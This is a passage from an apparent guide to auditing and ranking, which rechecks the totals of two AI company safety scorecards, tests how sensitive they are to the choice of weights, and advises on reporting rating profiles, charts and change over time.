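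An AI audit can set the threshold according to the harm the gate is meant to prevent. Level 2 of Authority to stop lets the overseer set aside a single output. That may be enough for a system that evaluates job applicants one at a time, if the overseer reviews each evaluation before it takes effect. It isn't enough for a system that places thousands of financial orders a minute, where the overseer has to stop the whole system at once. The regulator would then need a gate at level 4, which A, B and C would all fail. That may be the right verdict, and a ranking alone can't show that all three fail.

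The regulator should set the threshold before seeing the ratings, since afterwards it is easy to choose one that lets a favoured system through. It should also set few gates, because each one adds another chance of failing a good system by mistake. A gate is justified only where a weakness would be unacceptable whatever the other ratings are.

Some gates need a lot of evidence. Ali and colleagues allow no irreversible actions outside a platform's permissions. If a platform takes no such action in 20 test runs, the buyer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of runs would include one. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation. A published pass should therefore state how many runs the platform had to complete without a violation.

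## Checking a published ranking: two AI safety scorecards

Most people who use a total had no part in making it. They come across a ranking in a newspaper or a sales brochure and have to decide how far to trust it. If the publisher has also released the separate ratings, an outsider can test the ranking in an afternoon with a spreadsheet:

1. Reconstruct the rule. Find out what each level is worth, who set the weights and how the ratings became a total.
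2. Recompute the total from the published ratings and look into any mismatch.
3. Look for dominance, because no choice of positive weights can reverse those comparisons.
4. Change the weights and the level values within reason, and see which positions move.
5. Find out who gave the ratings and whether they agreed.
6. Find low ratings that reflect missing evidence, and recalculate with other values in their place.

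Two published scorecards of AI companies both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but a small change in the weights reverses that order in only one of them.

### How the two scorecards reach a total

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as rewards for finding faults and protection for whistleblowers. It grouped the indicators into six dimensions, which it calls domains. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades for the domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and each chose how to weight the indicators within a domain.

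The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the total.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Existential Safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has four indicators, and Information Sharing has ten. If an expert weights all indicators within a domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator has 2.5 times the influence of each Information Sharing indicator. Since the experts chose their own weights, an outsider can't reconstruct how they combined the indicators within each domain.

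Stelling and colleagues, who made the second scorecard for the nonprofit SaferAI, rate only the policies in which twelve companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. They rate each policy on 65 criteria, using seven verbal levels from 0 to 100%. They weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, which differs from asking what trade-offs the weights imply. Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total. A few criteria can be met in two ways, such as running thorough evaluations in-house or hiring outsiders to run them, and the higher of the two scores counts. They publish the weights and all 780 ratings, with quotations and reasons, so an outsider can check every step.

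### Recomputing the totals

The table shows the institute's letters and totals. The last column gives the average of the letters, converted to grade points.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Published total | From letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
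| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | 0.12 |

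Totals calculated from the letter grades are lower than the published totals for every company, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Random errors would make some totals too high and others too low, so the institute probably averaged unrounded domain scores and rounded each one down to a letter for display, though this is an inference from the numbers. Several published figures fit this explanation. Anthropic's total of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its overall grade is a C+. xAI's 0.65 is closer to a D- (0.7), but its grade is an F. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives one unrounded domain score, OpenAI's 2.54 for Risk Assessment, which is also closer to a B- but which the institute shows as a C+. All nine totals fall within the range that rounding down would allow.

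Rounding would also explain why Alibaba Cloud's total is 0.01 lower than Z.ai's, even though it has the same letters in five domains and a better one in Governance. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, and a D- starts at 0.7, so the two companies may be almost level in Governance. If Z.ai has 0.65 there and Alibaba Cloud 0.75, a combined lead of only about 0.16 points in the other five domains would put Z.ai 0.01 ahead overall. Companies with the same letters can easily differ by that much, so a careful reader would treat these two as tied.

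Checking the figures also turns up mistakes. The Future of Life Institute grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but Z.ai is fifth and DeepSeek eighth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East makes the same mistake.

The SaferAI totals are easier to check. For the five highest-scoring companies, Stelling and colleagues report these figures, in percent.

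| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |

Averaging the four dimensions reproduces all twelve published totals to within a percentage point. Anthropic gets 34.25 and OpenAI 33.25.

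### Comparisons that need no total

Nine companies make 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one company dominates the other on the institute's letter grades. Anthropic dominates all eight others, OpenAI dominates the seven below it, and Google DeepMind dominates the six below it. The total ranks the dominant company higher in 30 of the 31 pairs, and the exception is Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

Companies with the same letter grade may have different underlying scores, so dominance on letters is weaker than dominance on scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain because it tested for more kinds of risk and used more varied outside testers. Anthropic therefore doesn't dominate OpenAI on the unrounded scores. It would still keep its overall lead under almost any change of weights, because even if its Risk Assessment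 score is as low as a C+ allows, that domain would have to carry more than two thirds of the total weight before OpenAI moved ahead.

In the SaferAI study, one company dominates the other in only 33 of the 66 pairs. OpenAI dominates nine of the other eleven companies. The exceptions are Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that scores 3 points higher than OpenAI on governance. Anthropic also dominates nine companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dominates the other, because OpenAI leads by 6 points on identification and 7 on analysis, while Anthropic leads by 3 on treatment and 14 on governance.

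### Reversing the top two

A weight-range analysis asks how far a weight can move before two systems or companies change places. Let g be the weight on governance, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is then

14g − 10(1 − g)/3,

because Anthropic trails by 10 points in all on the other three. The lead disappears at g = 0.19. The published weight is 0.25, so a reader who thinks governance deserves 18% of the total and the other dimensions about 27% each should rank OpenAI first. OpenAI also takes the lead if identification gets more than about 36%, or analysis more than about 34%, with the rest shared equally. The dimension scores are whole percentages, so these limits are approximate.

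Other common ways of combining the same four scores also favour OpenAI.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 34.25 | 33.25 |
| 15% for governance, the rest shared equally | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Equal weights after standardising | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Geometric mean | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| Lowest dimension | 21 | 28 |

Standardising matters here because governance scores range from 7 to 49% across the twelve companies, while analysis scores range only from 5 to 28%. Governance therefore has the most influence on which company ranks first, even though the weights are nominally equal. Standardising gives every dimension the same spread, so Anthropic's 14-point lead on governance counts for less and OpenAI's 7-point lead on analysis counts for more.

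None of these rules is better justified than the published one, and the table doesn't show that OpenAI's policy is better. If every division of the weights among the four dimensions were equally likely, Anthropic would still come first in 57% of cases. But a ranking that depends on such choices can't establish who is first. Both companies stay ahead of the rest unless the weights are extreme. Meta passes Anthropic only if analysis gets more than about three quarters of the weight, and OpenAI dominates Meta. G42 passes OpenAI only if governance gets more than 80%.

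The same analysis shows which parts of the institute's ranking depend most on the weights. With the institute's letter grades, Meta ranks above Alibaba Cloud unless Current Harms, the domain for safety tests and actual incidents, gets more than 39% of the weight. But xAI would pass Z.ai if Current Harms got less than about 11% instead of 17%. Their order is more sensitive because xAI has published a safety policy and Z.ai hasn't, but xAI got an F for Current Harms, where reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had undressed people, including minors, in images.

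Rankings in other fields can move much more. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) reviewed ten indices that rank countries by the state of their environment. With both rankings rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a country's rank differed by 45 points on average between the 2018 editions of two of these indices, the Environmental Performance Index and the ecological footprint.

Those two indices measure different things, but changing only the weights in an index can also move countries many places. Stevens et al. cite a 2022 study by Pinar that applied alternative weights to the Environmental Performance Index. The ranks of 67 countries changed by at least 30 places, and 37 countries moved by at least 50. A search through many sets of weights will include some that few people would defend, so figures like these show how far a rank can move, not how far it usually would. They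 are still a reason for publishers to report a range of ranks beside each country's single rank.

### Other values for the levels

A total depends on the values chosen for the levels as well as the weights chosen for the dimensions. On the institute's scale, the level values are unevenly spaced. Moving up from an F to a D- adds 0.7 points, while most other steps add 0.3.

This unevenness doesn't affect the order of the companies on the published letters. As with the invented audit, we can check this by counting how many of each company's six letters reach each grade. With equal weights, the ranking stays the same whatever values we give the letters, as long as better letters get higher values and the same values apply to all six grades a company receives. The order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral.

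The grade-point values could still have made a difference earlier, when the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades of several reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give one company an F and a C-, and another company a D- and a D. On the grade-point scale, both companies average 0.85. If F were worth 0 and each grade were worth one point more than the grade below it, the first company would average 2 and the second 1.5. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't find out whether such cases affected the domain scores.

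Readers can recalculate the SaferAI study's scores because all the ratings are public. The values at the bottom of the scale deserve the most attention, because the median company scores only 18%. With equal weights, a company that barely mentions each of ten criteria (10% each) scores 10%, while one that covers a single criterion excellently (90%) and ignores the rest scores 9%. If a bare mention were worth 5% instead, the first company would score 5% and rank below the second. Someone who believes that vague promises are worth almost nothing could recalculate the table with a lower value for that level and see which companies fall.

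### A C+ with a D+ inside it

Changing the weights tests whether the companies stay in the same order, but many readers look at the grade itself. Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for Information Sharing with a D+ for Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute calls Existential Safety the industry's weakest domain, and one reviewer described Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

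A complete failure on Existential Safety would barely change the total. If Anthropic's score for it fell to zero, its total would drop from 2.66 to about 2.4, still a C+. A buyer of chatbot services might accept that, since openness about a product is useful to them whatever happens with future systems. Someone who thinks losing control of advanced AI is the main danger would not accept any amount of openness as compensation, and should use a gate. If the gate requires at least a C for Existential Safety, all nine companies fail.

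The institute publishes the letter grades that let readers see this for themselves. The two news stories leave those grades out. Both lead with Anthropic's first place and its C+, and neither mentions its D+.

### Who gave the ratings

The institute's reviewers include well-known researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and it says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But their individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can calculate how well they agreed. The published letter grades are very consistent across domains, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 when converted to grade points, almost as high as in the bank's comparison of AI platforms. Here too the cause could be a halo effect, since reviewers who graded several domains saw the company's name each time. It could also be a large real difference between the leading companies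 and the others.

If the same people graded all nine companies in a domain, a strict reviewer probably does little to distort comparisons between companies in that domain. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because different people graded different domains. The published letter grades average 0.4 grade points in Existential Safety and 1.6 in Information Sharing. Part of that gap could come from harsher reviewers in Existential Safety, although their written comments also describe serious faults in the companies' plans.

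Strictness also matters for totals close to a grade boundary. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If five reviewers had graded one of its domains and one of them had given a B- instead of a C, OpenAI's total would have risen by about 0.02, roughly enough to reach the higher grade. The institute's table shows OpenAI falling from C+ to C since the winter edition, but that fall may reflect a very small change.

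In the SaferAI study, one researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another first scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The study acknowledges that the line between its 25% level ("partially addressed") and 50% level ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving three of OpenAI's ratings from 25% to 50% would add 1.15 points to its total and eliminate Anthropic's lead. The published reasons for each rating are therefore valuable, because readers can check the quotation behind any rating they doubt.

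The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, which came third. G42 may have placed well because people who know the criteria helped it write a policy that meets them, so the disclosure doesn't show that the authors favoured it. But a reader who relies on G42's rank should check its ratings, especially its 38% for governance.

### When missing evidence becomes a low score

A low rating can mean that a company does something badly or that outsiders can't see what it does. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish the details. It also can't verify the companies' own reports.

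To fill some of the gaps, the institute sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The four companies that didn't answer are at the bottom of the ranking. Not answering can lower a company's score in two ways, because answering the survey is one of the indicators for Information Sharing, and the reviewers have less evidence for the other domains. A lower score for not answering may be a fair judgement of a company's openness, but it is weaker evidence that the company is less careful. For DeepSeek and Mistral, low scores on public safety tests also suggest less care.

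The reviewers disagreed on how to treat missing information. In Governance, some found too little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F. If DeepSeek had the same C as OpenAI in Governance, its total would rise from 0.47 to between 0.69 and 0.80, depending on what score its F stands for, and it would pass xAI. With the same change, Z.ai would reach about 1.1 to 1.2, still below Meta. The order of the lowest-ranked companies therefore depends on how the reviewers treated missing information, while the gap between the top four companies and the rest is less sensitive to it.

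The law in a company's home country can also affect what it publishes. The institute points out that Chinese companies answer to binding rules and influential official standards, which may partly explain why they make few voluntary safety promises. It gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules so they could take this into account. According to NDTV, Mistral objects more broadly that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, which includes releasing models for anyone to download and change.

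Stelling and colleagues give 0% to anything a policy doesn't mention, arguing that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. A careful company with a thin policy therefore scores below a company that ignores its detailed policy. As an example of a company not following its policy, they say that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had promised in its policy to share evaluation results. They also check whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to flag any danger.

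Their total is therefore best read as a grade for the commitments in a company's document. Readers who take it as a safety grade have to assume that companies keep these commitments and that the processes they describe work.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind swap places

Five companies appear in both scorecards: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two rankings put them in the same order, except for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in the institute's index (2.01 to 1.32) but lower in the SaferAI study (20% to 21%).

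Most of the disagreement comes from what the two scorecards cover. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's policy commits more explicitly to modelling how harm could occur and to monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind's policy relies more on optional wording, such as plans that "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues also note that AI Lab Watch, the other scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counts factors such as safety research and reports on individual models.

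The institute also counts much that doesn't appear in a company's policies. Meta got a D- for Current Harms after incidents with sexual chatbots and a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. Its whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising it. Google DeepMind also has problems, including complaints of retaliation, but its outside testing and record of safety research put it ahead of Meta.

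Scope doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The institute's Safety Frameworks domain covers the same kind of policy and uses indicators developed by SaferAI, yet Google DeepMind comes out ahead there too, with a C against Meta's C-. The remaining disagreement could come from different judges, different weights or newer documents. Both gaps are also small. The institute's grades differ by one step and the SaferAI study's scores by about one percentage point. In the SaferAI study, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter. Neither scorecard gives much reason to prefer one company's policy to the other's.

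Agreement between the two scorecards is less reassuring than it looks, because SaferAI gave the institute its underlying evidence on the policies. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, but a mistake in that evidence could affect both rankings.

The SaferAI scores are also partly out of date. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version drops Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally if a risk threshold is near, and makes a pause depend partly on competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Anyone citing Anthropic's one-point lead should check it against that update first. On the newer policies, the institute's reviewers still put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, with a B- against a C+.

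Rankings can also differ because they measure different things under the name "safety." Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations of how well AI models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index rates models, not companies, so a developer's model could rank first even if the developer doesn't protect whistleblowers or have any plan for more powerful systems.

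This kind of disagreement can be extreme among environmental rankings. Stevens et al. separated indices that include human health, welfare or policy from those that cover only nature. The two kinds were unrelated or negatively correlated, so a country that did well on one could do badly on the other. Rich countries score well on clean drinking water and sanitation regardless of the state of their rivers and forests. A representative of New Zealand's dairy farmers used the country's high place in one of the broader indices to argue that its farming does less environmental damage than farming elsewhere, despite decades of research to the contrary.

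### The case for publishing a total

Both scorecard teams have reasons for publishing a single figure. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring and how regulators treat them. They also want regulators, investors and customers to be able to use the results. The Future of Life Institute wants a picture that both specialists and the general public can understand and that shows progress from one edition to the next.

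There is some evidence that a published ranking puts pressure on companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the institute's winter edition, reported that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Their answers gave the public new information. But xAI stopped answering in 2026, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Companies may also respond to individual grades as much as to the total, since a company that wants a better grade for whistleblowing knows what to publish but can't work that out from a total of 2.01.

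One of the totals in the SaferAI study is a good argument for improvement and doesn't rank any company. The study takes the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combines these scores using its usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median of 18%. An imaginary company with those scores would do at least as well as every real one on every criterion, so it couldn't rank below any of them under any choice of weights. The total shows that companies could do much better by copying what their competitors already promise.

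Tracking progress requires a consistent method. SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, rated all of a company's public documents, while the later study rates only the policies, so a difference between the two scores may come from the change in method. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, but it added two to Current Harms, on major incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. These changes may partly explain why some letter grades differ between its two latest editions.

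A total can also stay the same while something important changes. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in the winter edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and still a C+ in the summer, although the company had by then given up its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought this had undermined safety policies "across the board".

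## How to report a profile

An overall grade can stay at C+ while a company drops a major promise, which is a good reason to publish the separate ratings. But five numbers aren't much use unless readers also know what each one means, what evidence supports it and how certain the auditor is.

### What to print beside each rating

A profile should start with the definition of every score level. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which is for grading AI models' answers to medical questions, uses a scale from 1 to 5 but sometimes describes only levels 1, 3 and 5. It tells researchers either to write the missing descriptions before scoring starts or to use only the three described levels. Otherwise, graders would make up their own rules for a 2 or a 4.

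One level can also cover different situations. In a rubric for university mathematics, *From a Student's Question to the Half-Derivative* (2026) gives a 1 both to students who solve part of a task and to students who need help. It recommends recording which applies, since the lecturer would respond differently to each.

After the definition come the rating, the evidence and any disagreement between auditors. In the invented audit, suppose a second auditor has now rated all three systems independently. The full entry for one of A's ratings could read:

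> **System A scores 1 on authority to stop.** The overseer may report a problem, but somebody else decides what to do about it. A score of 2 would require the power to set aside a single output. The evidence comes from the operating manual and a staged fault, during which the overseer's console had no way to reject an output or stop the system. Both auditors gave a 1 before comparing notes.

Auditors should record their ratings before they discuss them, because discussion can hide how unclear a rubric is. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to calculate their agreement first and to keep the original scores after they settle on a final one. It suggests weighted kappa, a statistic that counts larger disagreements more heavily. With only 15 ratings, any such statistic is imprecise, so printing both auditors' ratings wherever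 they differ is more useful.

### When a rating comes from a measurement

When a rating is based on a measured rate, its uncertainty comes from the size of the test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight dimensions, each rated from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent): capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. It reports no average by default. If a decision needs one, the evaluators must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for that use.

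Evaluators use fixed bands to convert each measurement into a level. For example, one measure of oversight is how often an AI agent halts cleanly when told to stop. A rate below 20% gives a 0, and each further 20 points adds a level, so 80% or more gives a 4. They give every score a confidence interval, which they find by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results and measuring how much the score varies. If an agent halts in 41 of 50 tests, its rate is 82% and its level is 4. But the interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%, so its true level could well be 3.

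Raza and colleagues also set caps within dimensions. If 20% or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, its Safety level is 0 whatever its other results. If it asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its Oversight level can't exceed 1. This second cap creates a steep drop, because a rate of 80% scores 4 on that measure, while 79% limits the whole dimension to 1. In a test of 100 actions, a single action could make that difference, so the profile should show the measured rate and its interval as well as the level.

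The framework has no general rule for combining several measures into one level. Within Oversight, for example, an agent might score 4 for halting on command and 2 for accepting corrections. Averaging these to get a 3 requires the same assumptions as averaging dimensions. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework across different uses, and they list calibrating the thresholds as future work.

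### "Not assessed" is different from zero

A zero means the auditor looked and found the worst level. If the auditor couldn't look, the profile should say "not assessed". Prabhakar and colleagues apply this rule to national AI policies, which they rate from 1 to 5 on 25 criteria in five categories. A policy gets a 1 only if a documented search finds no relevant provision. If the evaluators can't tell from the search, for instance because an official text isn't available in a language they can assess, they mark the item "not scorable". They also publish the share of items they scored.

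Some scoring methods leave unscorable items out of the average and increase the weights of the rest. Suppose three items have equal weights, two score 5 and 3, and the third can't be scored. The average is 4, the same as if the third item had scored 4. Any total with missing scores depends on a guess like this, whereas a profile can show which scores are missing.

It also helps to separate "not assessed" from "not applicable". Raza and colleagues use "N/A" when no test suits a type of system, but also when they discard a test because at least 40% of its items appeared in the model's training data. In the second case, somebody could run a better test, and a buyer might want to ask for one.

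A gap can weaken comparisons too. If nobody had been able to inspect C's records, the auditor could no longer say that B dominates C, because C's Record keeping might deserve a 4. The auditor could still say that B is at least as good as C on the four dimensions rated for both systems, and that C could be ahead only on Record keeping.

### The finished profile

The two auditors agree on 12 of their 15 ratings and differ by one level on the other three. The table shows the first auditor's ratings, with the second auditor's in brackets where they differ.

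| Dimension | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop (gate: at least 2) | **1, fails** | 3 | 3 |
| Information | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Competence | 4 (3) | 3 | 3 |
| Time to act | 4 | 3 | 2 (3) |
| Record keeping | 3 | 3 | 3 (2) |

Below the table, the auditor prints the conclusions that follow from it:

- A fails the gate on Authority to stop, according to both auditors.
- B dominates C. This holds whichever auditor's ratings one uses.
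- Neither A nor B dominates the other, and neither do A and C.
- Every dimension was assessed for every system.
- The audit gives no total, because nobody has justified one.

The auditor should also tell readers which claims the ratings support. *When No Benchmark Exists* does this for a tool that compares the safety of language models. It lists the claims the tool's scores can support, the conditions each claim requires and the claims the scores don't support. For example, evaluators can say that one model scores higher than another only if they tested both with the same scenarios, rubric and AI judge. A similar list for the invented audit could look like this.

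| The auditor may say | The auditor may not say |
|---|---|
| "Neither auditor rated C above B on any dimension, and both rated B higher on Information." | "B is 15% better than C." |
| "A's overseer can report a problem but cannot stop the system." | "A has excellent oversight with one minor weakness." |
| "A rates higher than B on Information and Time to act, and lower on Authority to stop." | "A has better oversight than B." |
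| "One auditor gave C's Record keeping a 3 and the other a 2." | "C scores 2.5 for Record keeping." |
| "These ratings describe the versions we examined in November." | "B is safe." |

The claim that B is 15% better comes from dividing 15 by 13, which treats the totals as amounts of oversight. The 2.5 is also wrong, because the rubric has no such level. If the auditors can't agree, the profile should keep both ratings until one of them finds better evidence.

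### Tables, colours and bars

For three systems and five dimensions, a table is probably the best format, since it gives the exact ratings and has room for notes. A chart helps more when there are dozens of systems. The choice of chart depends partly on how accurately people can read it. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a review of research on how people read charts, the classic experiments found that people judge position along a common axis most accurately, followed by length, angle, area and finally colour.

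A heat map, a table with coloured cells, makes patterns such as a column of low ratings easy to spot. But readers can't rely on the colours alone. In the focus groups behind *Understanding and acceptability by Hispanic consumers of four front-of-pack food labels*, everyone understood red as bad and green as good, but people were unsure what amber meant. Each cell should therefore give its level as a number or in a few words, which also helps people who can't tell red from green.

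Bars on a common axis are easier to compare than colours, but they suggest that a 4 is twice as much as a 2. A row of dots over the names of the levels shows the same order without implying amounts. Stacking the bars for the five dimensions is worse, because the height of the stack is the unweighted sum.

Labels and layout matter as well. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* (Sander, Emmert and colleagues, 2015) examines the ten most used German websites that compare hospitals. It reports that publishing such comparisons has had only a small effect on hospital quality, partly because users find the formats hard to understand. An auditor should therefore state plainly that a higher level is better. Profiles have no overall order, but a website can let readers sort systems by the dimension they care about and can separately list those that fail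 a gate.

### Why a radar chart brings back a total

A radar chart has one axis for each dimension, all starting from the same centre. The designer marks each rating on its axis and joins the marks into a polygon. The polygon's area depends on the order of the axes, so the chart can mislead readers, who naturally take a larger polygon for a better system.

Each pair of neighbouring ratings forms a triangle with the centre. With five axes, the angle between neighbours is 72 degrees, so a triangle with ratings x and y has an area of ½ × x × y × sin 72°. Adding the five triangles gives

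area = 0.476 × (x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x3·x4 + x4·x5 + x5·x1).

The area is therefore a total, made by multiplying each rating by its neighbours. To see how arbitrary this total is, suppose A's Record keeping rating were 2 instead of 3, which would give A and B the same plain sum of 15.

| Order of the axes | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| Information, Competence, Authority, Time, Records | 19.0 | 21.4 |
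| Information, Competence, Time, Records, Authority | 21.9 | 21.4 |

B looks better in the first chart and A in the second, though the ratings are the same in both. A low rating shrinks the triangle on each side of it. If A's two low ratings are next to each other, they share a triangle and reduce the total area less.

*Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* gives the number of different orders for n axes as (n − 1)!/2, which is 12 for five axes. A has the larger area in six of these orders and B in the other six. With A's actual ratings, A's area is larger in all 12, by 7% in half of them and 13% in the rest.

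Researchers who use radar charts know about this problem. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, a paper on environments and human behaviour, says that it puts two axes opposite each other to get a symmetrical shape, and that a different order would have changed the area. *Multidimensional mechanics* compares biological materials using whichever order gives the largest area. That may suit a biologist looking for related properties, but a company could do the same to make its product look good.

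*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) describes the origami plot, which partly repairs the radar chart. It adds an extra axis between each pair of neighbours, so that a given rating contributes the same area whichever axis it is on. If the marks on the extra axes all lie at the same distance d from the centre, a rating of x in a five-dimension chart contributes x × d × sin 36°. The total area is then the sum of the ratings times a constant. The order of the axes no longer affects the area, but the chart makes the same assumptions as adding the ratings.

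### Reporting change over time

An auditor can report change by comparing a system with its earlier self, one dimension at a time. For example, the company behind A might give the system's overseer a stop button that works if a colleague agrees, but also let the system act faster and reduce monitoring.

| | Information | Competence | Authority to stop | Time to act | Record keeping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
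| A this year | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| A next year | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The sum is the same in both years, but a profile would show that Authority to stop rose by two levels, Information and Time to act each fell by one, and A now passes the gate. If B hasn't changed, A now dominates B as well. The auditor still can't say whether A's oversight has improved overall, because neither year's ratings dominate the other's.

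Small changes between audits may only be differences in judgement. The two auditors disagreed on one rating in five. If each of the five ratings had that same one-in-five chance of changing in a repeat audit of an unchanged system, at least one would change 67% of the time. Before announcing a change of one level, the auditor should check whether the evidence has changed.

The rubric can change too. Prabhakar and colleagues publish each update as a new version and keep the old one with its sources and cutoff date. When a new rubric is stricter, the auditor can also use it to rate last year's evidence, so readers can tell a change in the system from a change in the rubric.

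An auditor can describe a whole industry by counting the systems that reach a given score on a dimension. If 12 of 40 systems scored at least 3 last year for Authority to stop, and 22 of the same 40 do now, that is clear progress on one dimension. Counting requires no assumption about the size of the steps between scores.

### How people use profiles and summaries

Many designers of public report cards fear that a profile will confuse people. *Let Consumers Drill Down to Components of Roll-Up Scores*, guidance from the American health agency AHRQ, recommends offering a summary that readers can open to see its parts. It refers to an online experiment in which 550 Americans each chose one of 12 fictional clinicians. Of those who saw 12 detailed scores for each clinician, 36% chose a clinician who was dominated by another, compared with 23% of those who saw three summary scores and 26% of those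 who saw both.

The experiment shows that people can miss even dominance when there are too many numbers. It is weaker evidence about totals, since the people with summaries still saw a profile of three scores. The comparison was also a little unfair to the first group, because the researchers judged dominance by the three summary scores, which that group never saw. Some of its members may have found a good reason for their choice among the 12 details. An audit with five dimensions is closer to the version with three scores, and AHRQ sees no difficulty in showing four or five components at once.

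A similar study, *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, found no effect. In it, 414 people in four groups chose a hospital after seeing different amounts of information, and 97% chose the best one. With so few mistakes in any group, the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Food labels offer a more direct comparison. Britain's traffic light label is a profile, with a separate red, amber or green light for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt, while France's Nutri-Score is a single coloured grade. In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018) asked 12,015 people in 12 countries to rank three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five labels. The table shows how much each label raised the odds of a greater improvement in ranking,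 compared with a label that only lists quantities.

| Label | Type | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | Single grade, in colour | 3.07 |
| Traffic lights | Profile, in colour | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | Single grade, one colour | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | Warns of excessive levels, one colour | 1.28 |

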